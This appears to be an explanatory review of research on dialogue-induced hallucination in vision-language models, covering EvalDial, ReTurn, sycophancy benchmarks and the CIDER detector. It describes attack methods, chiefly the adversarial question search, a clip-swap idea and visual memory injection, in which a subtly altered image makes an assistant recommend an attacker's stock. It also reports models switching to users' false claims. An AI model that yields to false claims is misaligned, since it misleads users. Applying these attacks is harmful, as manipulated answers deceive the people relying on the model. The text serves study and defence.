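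A third example uses a map on which Asia is highlighted. The model identifies the highlighted continent correctly when this is the only question. If it has just named the map's dominant colour as light green, it answers "Africa", for no obvious reason. If the user first asks which continent is at the bottom, the model replies "Asia" and then gives "Europe" as the highlighted one, where it seems to avoid the word it has just used. A defence that only checked for words copied from the earlier dialogue into the answer would miss both errors.

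### Three kinds of earlier exchange

To measure how often this happens, Park and colleagues built a benchmark called EvalDial from seven existing datasets, four with questions about images and three with images to caption. They put an extra exchange before each original question or captioning instruction. There are three kinds:

| Kind | Source of the extra question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General | Ten questions that GPT-3 wrote to suit any image | "What is the dominant color in the image?" |
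| Random | VQA v2, with no regard to the image | "What kind of animals are these?" |
| Adversarial | A program that looks for a question about this image that will spoil the next answer | "What is the purpose of the cone around the dog's head?" |

General and random questions serve as comparisons, to show whether searching for adversarial questions finds ones that do more harm than these.

EvalDial contains only the extra questions. The model under test answers them itself, as it would in a real conversation, and some of its answers are false. When the map came with the random question about animals, the model replied that they were penguins, and then named the highlighted continent as Antarctica. The map had no penguins, so the model was building on its own mistake. The egg carton, by contrast, may well have been eco-friendly, so in that case a possibly true statement misled the model. The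 definition and the benchmark's scores cover both kinds of error.

### How the program finds an adversarial question

The program uses two vision-language models. One is the target, and the other writes questions. The writer's prompt starts with a fixed instruction, "Generate an image-related question regarding", followed by a list of topics such as small objects, landmarks, colours and foods. Each round of the search has four steps:

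1. The program adds random noise to the embeddings of the topic list and leaves the instruction unchanged. The noise follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation is a tenth of the average distance between token embeddings.
2. The writer receives the image and the altered prompt, and produces an exchange about the image.
3. The target receives the image, this exchange and the original test question, and answers the question.
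4. The program compares that answer with the correct one. If the answer is further from the correct one than the best result so far, the program keeps the noise and continues from there. Otherwise it discards the noise and tries again.

After the first step, the topic list is a set of vectors near "colors" and "foods" that no longer correspond to actual words. A small shift in these vectors can change the question to one about something else in the picture.

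This is a black-box attack on the target, but the program needs the correct answer to the test question. It must also feed altered embeddings to the writer, which is possible if the writer is an open model.

The noise comes from earlier work with a different goal. In *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023) randomly varied a prompt's embeddings and converted each result to the nearest real tokens. They made an image generator draw dogs when asked for a mountain, but only by putting fragments such as "turbo lhaff√" before the request, which anyone reading the prompt would see was wrong.

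Park and colleagues add the noise one step earlier, to the embeddings of the writer's instructions. The target and the user receive only the question that the writer produces from them. The writer is a language model trained to produce fluent text, so the noise usually leads to a different question rather than a jumble. The writer also has the image, so the question is usually about something in it.

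The search does not reward natural questions, however, because only the target's answer affects which noise the program keeps. Among the printed examples, the question about the dog's cone is something anybody might ask. Another asks the model to "take a creative photo of a hot dog", which is an odd request when the photo already exists. A third asks for the name of a leafy green vegetable "often referred to as 'lettuce'". All three are fluent, but a person reading the conversation might find the last two strange. Park and colleagues say that GPT-4 can write more natural-sounding questions.

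### An acceptance rule that accepts nothing

The objective and the acceptance rule, as printed, do not fit together. The program is supposed to maximise

$$L = -\mathrm{Sim}(A, \tilde{A}),$$

where $A$ is the correct answer, $\tilde{A}$ is the target's answer, and $\mathrm{Sim}$ is CIDEr, a score for captions that counts shared words and short phrases and gives more weight to rare ones. CIDEr is never negative, so $L$ is never above zero. An answer that shares nothing with the correct one gives $L = 0$, the highest possible value.

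But the printed algorithm starts with a threshold of 0 and keeps the noise only if $L$ is greater than the threshold. No answer can meet that condition, so the program would discard every variation and never move from its starting prompt. The code that produced the results must differ, perhaps by starting from a very low threshold or from the score of the first question. Maus and colleagues minimise their loss instead of maximising it, so the mismatch may have arisen in the switch from minimising to maximising.

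The output also has a smaller discrepancy. According to the explanation in the appendix, the program returns the best dialogue it found, but the printed steps overwrite the dialogue in every round and return the last one. Anyone reimplementing the generator from the paper would have to correct both discrepancies.

CIDEr is also an imperfect test of whether an answer is wrong, because it compares words. If the correct answer is "Styrofoam", the answer "foam" scores zero, just as "wood" would. The search could therefore favour a question that only changes how the model phrases a correct answer. This risk is smaller for multiple-choice questions, where the model picks from a fixed list, than for captions, which people can word in many ways.

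### How much the models lost

Adversarial dialogue reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions by a relative average of 13.1% and its CIDEr score on captions by 21.0%. MiniGPT-4 had the largest relative loss on questions, at 37.7%, and InstructBLIP had the largest on captions, at 59.6%. All three models date from 2023. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading dialogue also caused large losses in most of the newer models it tested.

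The averages probably understate how many answers changed. An extra exchange can cause a dialogue hallucination, where a right answer becomes wrong, but it can also correct a wrong answer, and these changes cancel out in the average.

The longer prompt alone could have caused the loss, since language models tend to do worse as their input grows. To test this, Park and colleagues repeated the test question several times in a row and scored only the last answer. Accuracy hardly changed, which makes length alone an unlikely explanation, although repeating a question lengthens the prompt without introducing a new topic.

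The caption scores are harder to interpret, because CIDEr also falls when a model describes the right things in different words or at a different length. Park and colleagues therefore also used FaithScore, which splits a caption into separate claims and estimates what share of them the image supports. For LLaVA-1.5, the score averaged over the three caption datasets fell from 0.89 to 0.76, which roughly means that the share of unsupported claims rose from 11% to 24%. So the extra exchange made the captions less accurate, even if some of the 21.0% drop reflects changes in wording. In one case, after a question about the colour and condition of a garage door, LLaVA-1.5 described a man throwing a frisbee in front of the garage. The reference caption mentions only a shabby garage next to a brown-red residential building.

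It is also worth asking how much the search adds. Park and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write question-and-answer pairs that would make a vision-language model hallucinate, and tested them on LLaVA-1.5:

| Source of the earlier dialogue | OKVQA | GQA | IconQA | NoCaps | Flickr30k | WHOOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 54.4 | 54.8 | 46.6 | 41.0 | 28.3 | 42.3 |
| Search with the writer model | 48.4 | 49.0 | 41.2 | 35.8 | 19.9 | 34.8 |

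The first three columns give accuracy on questions, and the last three give CIDEr scores for captions. The search produced lower scores on every dataset. If the average losses of 13.1% and 21.0% come from the same runs, LLaVA-1.5 must have scored about 53 on questions and 38 on captions without any added dialogue. GPT-4's dialogues would then have lowered those scores by only 2% to 3%.

The comparison favours the search, though, because GPT-4 wrote its questions without seeing the target's responses, while the search tried many questions and kept those that worked. If GPT-4 had written as many questions for each image as the search tried, and an attacker had picked the most harmful one, the gap might have been much smaller. The results do show that a capable model told to write a misleading question will usually fail without feedback from the target.

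How much the search adds over a random question depends on the task. Park and colleagues report results for all three kinds of dialogue with LRV-Instruction, a version of MiniGPT-4 that other researchers had trained to stop describing objects that aren't there. On IconQA, which asks about simple diagrams, its accuracy was 40.6% with no dialogue, 29.6% after a general question, 25.6% after a random question from another dataset and 25.2% after an adversarial one. On WHOOPS, a set of deliberately strange images to caption, its score fell from 33.1 to 26.8 after a random question and to 16.2 after an adversarial one, but rose to 36.4 after a general question.

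False statements in the dialogue can lower accuracy far more than EvalDial's questions do. In *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) inserted a description that contradicted the image on the point the next question asked about. The accuracy of the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model fell from 71.24% to 14.96%, while that of GPT-4V, the strongest model they tested, fell only from 60.49% to 52.00%. Cao, Cheng and colleagues also study misleading text, using five-turn conversations, in *VisDiaHalBench*. An attacker who can insert false statements into the history can mislead a model more easily than one who can only ask questions, but a defender could check those statements against the image.

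### Influence of the dialogue on the answer

Park and colleagues attribute these errors to a bias towards the dialogue at the expense of the image. Their evidence is a measure that they call the dialogue tokens attention ratio. Despite its name, it does not use the model's attention weights. It uses gradients, which indicate how much the probability of the answer would change if an input embedding changed slightly. For an answer of one token with probability $P$,

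$$R = \frac{\sum_j \left|\partial P / \partial \mathbf{d}_j\right|}{\sum_j \left|\partial P / \partial \mathbf{d}_j\right| + \sum_k \left|\partial P / \partial \mathbf{g}_k\right|},$$

where $\mathbf{d}_j$ are the embeddings of the earlier dialogue and $\mathbf{g}_k$ those of the image. The ratio is 0 if the answer is sensitive only to the image and 1 if it is sensitive only to the dialogue. The words of the current question are not included. For longer answers, the published formula adds up the ratios of all the tokens without dividing by their number, so it could exceed 1, but the reported values look like averages.

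On LLaVA, the ratio averaged 0.37 in 500 cases where adversarial dialogue had produced a hallucination and 0.19 in 500 cases without a hallucination. In a random pair with one case from each group, the hallucinated case would have the higher ratio about 93% of the time.

In Park and colleagues' measurements, the dialogue's share of the influence is about twice as large when the model hallucinates as when it doesn't. This doesn't support their conclusion that the model focuses more on the dialogue than on the image in hallucinated cases, because a ratio of 0.37 means the image still accounts for 63% of the measured influence. The dialogue does have more influence per token, since LLaVA-1.5 represents an image with 576 tokens and a short exchange takes up only a few dozen.

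Even that difference doesn't establish that attending to the dialogue causes the error. The ratio adds up over all the dialogue's tokens, so it would tend to be higher in the hallucinated cases if their dialogues were longer. Unclear images could also raise the ratio. When the hair in a photograph is hard to make out, the model may rely more on the text and also be more likely to make a mistake, even if the text is harmless.

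*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much LLaVA-1.5 attends to the image while naming objects in a caption. Attention to the image was higher on average when the model named an object that was really there, but this average is misleading because attention to the image declines over the course of a caption and hallucinated objects tend to come late. At the same position in the caption, attention to the image was usually as high for hallucinated objects as for real ones, or higher.

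Suppose, for example, that real objects receive attention of 0.50 early in a caption and 0.20 late, while hallucinated objects receive slightly more, 0.52 and 0.22. If 80% of the real objects come early and 80% of the hallucinated ones come late, the averages are 0.44 for real objects and 0.28 for hallucinated ones. Real objects then have a much higher average even though they receive less attention at each position. Repeated mentions also distorted the measured averages. When Zohrabi and colleagues looked only at the first mention of each object, the difference between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

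This result shows that a clear difference in averages can reverse when the comparison is limited to similar cases. The dialogue ratio may not have the same flaw, because the result comes from captioning without earlier dialogue and is based on attention weights rather than gradients.

To find out what causes an error, researchers have to intervene in the model. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) blocked the connections that carry information from the image while the model writes its answer, and measured how much accuracy fell. In one of their tasks, a user first asks which quarter of a picture contains the only yellow star, and then how many green objects that quarter contains. They compared several correct versions of the first reply. If the reply named only the quarter, blocking the image made the second answer less accurate.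 If it also listed the objects there by colour and shape, blocking the image made almost no difference. A reply of the same length that listed only the shapes did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

A model can answer from its own earlier replies when they contain what the question needs. Osaka and colleagues found this in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a much newer model than LLaVA-1.5, using artificial scenes and accurate replies. The finding suggests how a dialogue hallucination could arise, since a model that takes "red" from an earlier reply may have little need of the image. But a model can also be right to rely on the dialogue. If it had listed the objects correctly, it could count them from its list, and would presumably have a high dialogue ratio while doing so.

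Changing only the earlier exchange would test the explanation directly. If the drink were blue in the text and the model then described the hair as blue, the word in the dialogue would clearly be responsible. Blocking the answer's access to the dialogue inside the model, as Osaka and colleagues did with the image, would test the same explanation.

### Training on misleading dialogue

To reduce the errors, Park and colleagues train the model on conversations that contain misleading exchanges, a method they call adversarial instruction tuning. They start with standard data for teaching such models to follow instructions, where each conversation has several questions about an image, with good answers. They choose some of these questions at random and insert an exchange of one of EvalDial's three kinds before each. A vision-language model answers the inserted questions, so some of the answers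 are wrong.

Ordinary training on these conversations would teach the model to reproduce all the answers, including the wrong ones. Park and colleagues therefore leave the inserted answers out of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in \text{original}} \sum_j \log p(a_{i,j} \mid \text{image and all earlier text}).$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th token of the answer in round $i$. The sum includes only the original rounds, but the inserted exchanges stay in the earlier text. The model therefore learns to give the good answer even when a misleading exchange comes right before the question, without learning to produce the misleading replies.

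After this training, adversarial dialogue reduced accuracy on questions by an average of 5.4%, compared with 13.1% for LLaVA-1.5, and reduced caption scores by 1.4%, compared with 21.0%. The average FaithScore for captions also changed little, from 0.89 before the attack to 0.88 after it. Park and colleagues then tested histories with one, two and four rounds of extra dialogue. The trained model kept its performance when the extra rounds were general or random and lost less than LLaVA-1.5 when they were adversarial.

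The dialogue ratio also fell, from 0.37 to 0.25 in hallucinated cases, and it predicted which answers were hallucinated much less well. We would expect both changes if the explanation based on bias were correct. But training changes the whole model, so the lower ratio could be a side effect of better answers rather than their cause.

The choice of training data matters a great deal. In a separate experiment on IconQA, Park and colleagues added ordinary conversations, without any inserted exchanges, to the training data. The figures are accuracy in percent:

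| Ordinary conversations added | No dialogue | General | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.4 | 44.6 | 41.4 |
| 50,000 | 47.2 | 47.0 | 46.8 | 45.2 |
| 100,000 | 45.8 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 45.6 |
| 150,000 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.0 | 47.8 |
| 200,000 | 49.8 | 44.6 | 48.0 | 46.4 |

When trained without ordinary conversations, the model lost a quarter of its accuracy after a question as bland as "What is the dominant color in the image?", far more than it lost after the adversarial questions. It scored 41.4% under adversarial dialogue, hardly better than the 41.2% of LLaVA-1.5 without the special training. Adding 50,000 ordinary conversations to the training data removed most of the weakness.

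The differences among the last four rows are probably mostly due to chance. Every figure is a multiple of 0.2, as it would be for a test with 500 questions, and a score on a test of that size can easily be off by four points in either direction. The 34.4% is too low to be explained by chance.

The main limitation of these results is that the model was tested on the same kinds of dialogue it was trained on. The images and questions differ, but the inserted exchanges come from the same sources, including the same search program. The test may also have been easier for the trained model than for the original. EvalDial's questions were made in advance, and if the search for them targeted the original LLaVA-1.5, the trained model never faced questions chosen to mislead it. An adaptive attacker would rerun the search against the trained model.

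LRV-Instruction was also trained against hallucination, with added instructions that have negative answers, such as that an object is not in the picture. This training helped little against misleading dialogue, which cut the model's accuracy on IconQA by 38%. Adversarial instruction tuning might be just as specific to the exchanges in its training data, and protect less against a user who insists on something false or a conversation that goes wrong slowly over ten turns.

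EvalDial also cannot show whether the training makes a model worse at using relevant dialogue. All its test questions make sense without the extra exchange, so a model that ignored the earlier dialogue would lose nothing and get a perfect result. Training on conversations with irrelevant insertions could teach a model to do this, although the original rounds in the same conversations may counteract the effect where they refer to one another. Testing the trained model on questions that need the dialogue, such as "About how many?", would show whether this happens.

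## When earlier turns and the present image disagree

A model that ignored the earlier dialogue would avoid dialogue hallucinations, but it would also fail whenever the user refers back to it. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a car, asks what colour it is, then uploads a second photograph and writes "And this one?". The model needs the earlier question but not the earlier answer. If the person instead asks whether the car in the first photograph has a roof rack, the model needs that photograph and should disregard the second. For every request, it has to work out which earlier question, answer or image is relevant and ignore the rest.

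In *When History Helps and Hurts*, Sun, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called ReTurn to test this. Its questions always depend on the earlier conversation, unlike EvalDial's.

### Four conditions with the same correct answer

ReTurn has 7,000 tasks based on short video clips. Half of them depend on the picture and half on the sound. Let $a(q, m)$ be the answer that clip $m$ supports for question $q$, and let the subscripts $h$ and $c$ stand for the history and the current turn. The correct answer is always one of

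$$a(q_h, m_c) \quad \text{or} \quad a(q_c, m_h),$$

an earlier question applied to the current clip, or a current question about an earlier clip.

The tasks form 3,500 matched pairs. Within a pair, the question, the clip it is about and the correct answer stay the same, and only the other clip changes. In the Reconfirm and Retrieve conditions that clip agrees with the correct answer or competes with it only weakly. In Reground and Rebind it supports a different answer. These invented examples show the pattern:

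| Condition | Earlier clip and question | Current clip | Final request | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconfirm | A red car. "What colour is the car?" | A red car | "Answer my first question for this clip." | Red |
| Reground | A blue car. "What colour is the car?" | A red car | "Answer my first question for this clip." | Red |
| Retrieve | A red car. "Where is it parked?" | A kitchen | "What colour is the car in the first clip?" | Red |
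| Rebind | A red car. "Where is it parked?" | A blue car | "What colour is the car in the first clip?" | Red |

The model writes its own earlier replies, so any mistakes stay in the conversation. Every task also has a single-turn version that supplies the complete question and the right clip. Without this version, a wrong answer in conversation could just mean the question was too hard.

### Direct questions and conversations

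Sun and colleagues tested 13 models, of which six accept both images and audio, four accept only images, and three accept only audio. Median accuracy on open-ended questions was 93.7% in the single-turn version and 72.3% in conversation.

Most of the loss comes from longer conversations. With two turns that contain clips, the median drop from the single-turn score was 6.8 percentage points, and with five it was 34.5. The short and long tasks do not always use the same items, so length may not explain all of this. The next table gives open-ended accuracy in the long conversations, in percent, for the median of all 13 models and for four of them:

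| Model | Evidence | Reconfirm | Reground | Retrieve | Rebind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 13 | – | 79.5 | 48.5 | 78.9 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | Picture and sound | 91.3 | 73.1 | 93.8 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Picture | 89.4 | 64.1 | 92.7 | 79.2 |
| StepAudio 3 | Sound | 98.7 | 99.0 | 91.0 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | Picture | 80.1 | 63.8 | 60.1 | 23.0 |

The median model finds the right earlier clip about four times in five when the current clip offers no tempting answer, and only one time in five when it does. The strongest models do far better, but the conflict still lowers their scores a lot. Qwen3.7-Plus drops by 25 points from Reconfirm to Reground and by 13 or 14 from Retrieve to Rebind. None of the 13 models comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so we can't infer from these results how those companies' assistants would do.

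A high Reconfirm score is weak evidence of competence, because a model can be correct by repeating its answer about the first clip. In long multiple-choice conversations, InternVL3.5 scored 92.9% on Reconfirm but 12.2% on Reground, roughly what we would expect from a model that didn't use the new clip.

StepAudio 3 has the opposite problem. It applies an earlier question to the latest recording almost perfectly, but when the user asks about an earlier recording and the latest one supports a different answer, it answers correctly only about half the time. A model that preferred the latest recording would show this pattern. Telling every model to rely less on its history would therefore help some and harm others.

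The size of these gaps depends partly on how Sun and colleagues made and scored the benchmark. They developed it mainly with Qwen3-Omni, looking for questions it could answer directly and for measurable effects of the history, so the gaps are probably larger than in a random sample of conversations. Models also did the checking and scoring, with no human review. When a different model scored a sample of answers under a simpler rubric, the estimated gap between direct and conversational accuracy shrank from 17.3 to 10.8 points for Qwen3-Omni and from 32.5 to 29.2 for MiniCPM-o 4.5. The gap remained for all three models they rechecked.

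### Remembering the question and still getting it wrong

One explanation for the Reground errors is that the model has forgotten the earlier question. To test this, Sun and colleagues asked three models to repeat it. They also ran the tasks again with the question restated in the final turn. The figures are percentages for open-ended Reground tasks, short and long together:

| Model | Recalls the earlier question | Answers it for the new clip | Answers it after a restatement |
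|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 99.8 | 84.1 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 96.8 | 81.8 | 95.2 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 60.5 | 58.3 | 92.6 |

Forgetting may explain many of MiniCPM-o's errors, but the two Qwen models can nearly always repeat the question and still get 16% and 18% of the tasks wrong.

Neutralising the old answer in the history made almost no difference to MiniCPM-o and lowered the scores of Qwen3-Omni by 2.6 points and Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash by 13.1. If the models were going wrong simply by copying that answer, neutralising it should have helped. Perhaps they were answering the old question about the old clip again, which they could do without the written answer.

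Multiple-choice questions also require the model to retrieve the list of options, which appears only with the original question. Restating the question alone raised Qwen3-Omni's Reground accuracy from 57.8% to 72.7% on a sample of 128 tasks, while restating only the options raised it to 99.2%. The options show what each letter means, but they also hint at the question, since a list of four colours makes it fairly obvious what was asked.

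For Rebind, Sun and colleagues first checked whether the earlier clip was still available to the model. They asked three models a separate factual question about it, and accuracy was between 67% and 86%, compared with 90% to 92% when they supplied the clip directly. So some of the clip's information is harder to access, but much of it is still available. Removing the current clip raised Qwen3-Omni's Rebind accuracy from 52.7% to 92.2%, but it also shortened the input, so this is not a clean test of whether the two clips compete.

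A better test replaces the current clip with one that supports a different wrong answer. In the invented example, a green car would replace the blue one, and the question would still be about the red car in the first clip. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy barely changed, from 52.6% to 51.7%, but the number of answers matching the new clip rose from 1 to 374 out of 1,024. When the model was wrong, the current clip often determined which wrong answer it gave. The effect was smaller in the other two models with published counts, at 97 of 1,024 for MiniCPM-o and 136 of 1,022 for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash.

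Sun and colleagues hypothesize that the model tends to keep a question paired with the clip that arrived in the same turn and has trouble pairing it with a clip from another turn. This would explain both kinds of failure.

### What an attacker could do with this

To construct ReTurn's conflicts, Sun and colleagues chose clips according to the answers the clips support. They did not run an automated search for the clip that would do the most damage to each model. An attacker who ran such a search could probably do more harm.

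The clip swap shows that an attacker might not need to search. Getting a green car into the current turn would often be enough to make Qwen3-Omni call the first car green. The attacker would need a way to do that, such as placing a picture on a web page that an assistant opens for its user. The user's question can then be ordinary, with no odd word or false statement for anyone to notice. Its correct answer doesn't change, because the question names the clip it is about.

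The wrong answer would be true of the most recent image, so a consistency check that compared the answer with that image would pass it, unless the check first identified which image the question was about.

### Restating the request and training on conversations

Restating the old question is the simplest remedy, and it harmed at most 1% of the open-ended Reground answers. It doesn't help with Rebind, where the question is already complete, so Sun and colleagues added a second measure. Their program restates the earlier question when a request refers to one, and when a request names an earlier clip, it halves the model's attention weights on the other clips and on its own past replies. On 500 development tasks, the combination raised open-ended accuracy from 71.4% to 78.2% for Qwen3-Omni and from 59.8% to 77.8% for MiniCPM-o.

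The program selects a measure based on explicit phrases such as "the first clip". People often write "that one" or "the other picture" instead, and the program might then be unable to select a measure.

Training helped less. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni on 1,018 examples from short conversations, its open-ended accuracy in conversation rose from 77.3% to 80.7%, with no loss on direct questions. After training, 261 answers changed from wrong to right and 90 from right to wrong. On the long Rebind tasks, the trained model scored only 26.2%, up from 19.5%. This was a single training run with a small set of examples, so it is weak evidence of how much training could help.

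### A model's own earlier replies

The clips in ReTurn conflict by design. In an ordinary conversation about one picture, the model more often causes the conflict itself by describing something that isn't there and later relying on that description.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, studied such conversations with a system called CEDI. A language model plays a user with a goal, such as finding a parking space, and adapts its questions to the replies. The model uses a list of the objects in the picture, with their attributes and relations. Some of its questions contain a false premise, such as what the man is using to eat the cake when the picture shows a cake but no man.

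To measure the effect of the history, they ran five models twice, once with the conversation so far and once with each question on its own. With the history, three measures got worse on average:

- A hallucination score from a GPT-4-based grader rose by 11.7 percentage points.
- The graph edit distance rose by 31.7. This is the number of changes, weighted by cost, needed to turn the scene described by the model into the scene in the picture.
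- The share of real objects that the model mentioned fell by 5.7 percentage points.

According to Li, Wang and colleagues, a model that sees its own replies tends to repeat and extend them instead of describing something new.

The edit distance grows both when the model makes false statements and when it leaves real things out. The models mentioned fewer real objects with the history, so omissions must account for some of the 31.7. The GPT-4-based grader avoids that problem but is not very reliable, and its scores correlated only weakly with the number of errors that people found (between −0.02 and 0.33, depending on the model).

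The rate per turn is easier to interpret. Without the history, 21% to 25% of the objects the models mentioned after the opening turns were not in the picture. With the history, the share started near 26%, rose to 30% to 32% within the first third of the conversation and then stayed around 30%. This increase is moderate and comes early, which doesn't suggest that errors keep multiplying as the conversation continues. All five models are small and date from 2025 or earlier.

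History can also help if it is correct. In *MULTIVERSE*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write 647 conversations, most of them four turns long, about subjects such as charts, mathematics and computer code. They tested 18 models in two settings, one with GPT-4o's reference replies as the history and the other with the model's own replies. With the reference replies, most models scored higher in the fourth turn than in the first. LLaVA-1.5, one of the weakest, rose from 9.1 to 31.8.

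Scores were much lower when the models continued from their own replies instead of the reference replies. The largest drop was 44.64%, for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. This must be a relative figure, since the model averaged only 48.0 with the reference replies, and the first turn has no history, so it is the same in both settings. Some of the drop may reflect style, because a model that can see GPT-4o's replies can imitate them, and GPT-4o is also the judge.

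GPT-4o had the highest average score, 49.6. Lee and colleagues describe this as a success rate of 50%, which makes ordinary conversation look harder than it was. The score multiplies the share of checklist items that a reply satisfies by a quality rating, so a reply that satisfies 70% of the items and gets 7 out of 10 for quality scores 49. The scores are useful mainly for comparing the two kinds of history, and less useful for measuring how often conversations fail.

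### Users who say something false about the picture

A user can also introduce the conflict by describing the picture wrongly. In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how 20 models respond when a user repeats such an error. Each conversation has ten questions about one image. The first three describe the subject correctly, and the other seven repeat the same mistake, such as calling a train a bus.

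On average, the models corrected about 56% of the mistakes about what something was, 41% of those about a visible property such as its colour, and 15% of those about its location. The rate for location stayed low when Ma and colleagues tried other wrong words, but the difference between the other two rates did not hold up. The models objected to only about 1% of correct descriptions, so the corrections weren't just a general tendency to object.

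A model doesn't always need to correct a user's mistake. If someone asks what colour the bus is and the picture shows a single red train, "red" is a helpful answer. But the false description stays in the dialogue history, and Zhong and colleagues found that a false statement there can make a model answer a later question about the same point incorrectly.

More direct pressure comes from a user who asserts a wrong answer. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tried this on five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The questions were about clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and social stereotypes. For each model they kept only the questions that it had answered correctly without pressure. They then asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways: as a plain statement, as the user's belief, with confidence, with a claim to authority,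 or as what other people think. In one setting the claim came together with the question, and in the other it came after the model had answered. The table shows how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer, in percent, averaged over the five ways:

| Model | Claim together with the question | Claim after the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-4 | 59.6 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 43.4 | 44.0 |
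| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| Grok-4.2-Reasoning | 36.9 | 10.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 17.0 | 23.6 |

Grok was misled much less often when it had already given the right answer, but Claude and Gemini were misled more often, and GPT-5.4-Mini about as often. Several of the five models are small versions built for speed and low cost, so the strongest current models may do better.

The plain statement worked best, averaging 57.9% when it came together with the question, compared with 45.1% for the claim to authority. One flat sentence that contradicts the picture is therefore more effective than an elaborate story, even though anyone who can see the picture would recognise the sentence as false.

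The pathology questions had the highest rates. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 deferred to the user in its reasoning in 95.7% of these cases when the claim came in a second turn, compared with 76.4% when it came with the question. But all of these questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guesses gets half of them right, and the test keeps only the correct guesses. It can be reasonable to give up a guess when someone else sounds sure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) studied such reversals more generally in eleven leading models and found that pressure had several times the effect on questions where a model was close to undecided.

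Islam and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning causes the wrong answer. For questions on which a model had accepted all five kinds of false claim, they replaced its reasoning with the reasoning it had written without the false claim, then had it answer again with the image and the claim still present. This restored the correct answer in 79.2% of cases on the mathematical figures, but only 31.4% on the pathology images. The restored reasoning presumably contains most of the solution to a mathematics problem, so the model may only need to copy the result. For a pathology image, the reasoning may be little more than a statement of what the image seems to show.

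A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on these rates but would be useless to a user who had spotted a real mistake. Huang and Zhang similarly note that tests that count every changed answer don't distinguish a correction from giving in to pressure. The kind of pressure matters too. In *Benchmarking Gaslighting Negation Attacks Against Reasoning Models* (2025), the user denies the model's correct answer ("No, that's incorrect. Please verify your answer.") without proposing another. Huang and Zhang found that the ranking of their eleven models when the user asserted the opposite was almost unrelated to the ranking when the user merely challenged the answer, so resistance to a denial is a poor predictor of resistance to a false claim.

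In *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) used brain scans to investigate whether models with better vision are harder to talk out of what they see. They measured how well the image encoders of 12 small open models predicted activity in people's visual cortex, then sent each model 6,400 two-turn prompts designed to talk it out of a correct answer. Models that better predicted activity in the early visual areas tended to give in less, with a correlation of −0.44. With only 12 models, this is suggestive at best. They also compared six brain regions with five kinds of manipulation, and only one of the 30 correlations was statistically significant, when chance alone would produce one or two.

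### An altered image that stays in the conversation

In most chat systems, an uploaded image stays in the context until the conversation ends. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this to target the user. The attacker changes a photograph so slightly that people would hardly notice, and posts it online. Someone who likes the picture uploads it to an assistant and asks where it was taken. The model answers correctly, and the conversation moves on. But if the person later asks about a topic the attacker has chosen, such as which stock to buy, the model makes the attacker's recommendation.

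The altered image could still have this effect when more than 25 unrelated turns and over 10,000 tokens of conversation separated it from the question. Schlarmann and Hein counted a success only if the recommendation appeared at the right moment and nothing related to it had appeared earlier. The attack also worked when the user phrased the question differently, though slightly less often.

Success rates varied between topics and between the three open models Schlarmann and Hein tested, and the newer Qwen3-VL was generally harder to attack than Qwen2.5-VL. A low average success rate is not very reassuring, because an attacker can test many images in private and post only the ones that work. A more important limit is that the attacker needs access to the internals of the target model or of the model it was adapted from. Images made for Qwen3-VL also worked on two models that other developers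 had adapted from it, but Schlarmann and Hein have not shown the attack on models available only through a company's interface. They tested only conversations with a single image.

In this attack the question and the dialogue are both ordinary, and the wrong answer isn't about the image, so comparing the two would reveal nothing. A defender would have to detect the alteration itself or ask the question about stocks again without the image.

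## Checking whether the image agrees with the question or the answer

An image altered for an attack such as visual memory injection looks normal to the person who uploads it, so a defender needs a program to find it. One approach is to use embeddings to measure how well the image matches the question or the answer, because an alteration that changes how a model interprets the image may also change that match. The detector CIDER compares the image with the question, and MirrorCheck compares the image with the model's description of it.

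### Denoising the image and comparing it with the question

*Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) presents CIDER, a defense against one kind of attack. The attacker sends a request the model should refuse, together with a picture whose pixels a program has adjusted until the model complies.

Xu and colleagues used the encoders of LLaVA-1.5 to compare 40 harmful requests with five altered images and five ordinary photographs. For any given request, the altered images nearly always had higher cosine similarity to it than the photographs did. But similarity varied so much between requests that a single cut-off would not separate the altered images from the photographs.

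CIDER therefore measures how much the similarity changes when it cleans the image. A diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise from pictures, runs for 350 small iterations, and the program computes a new embedding after every 50. Let $\mathbf{t}$ be the embedding of the question, $\mathbf{o}$ that of the original image, and $\mathbf{d}_1, \dots, \mathbf{d}_7$ those of the seven denoised versions. CIDER flags the image if, for any $j$,

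$$\cos(\mathbf{t}, \mathbf{o}) - \cos(\mathbf{t}, \mathbf{d}_j) > \tau.$$

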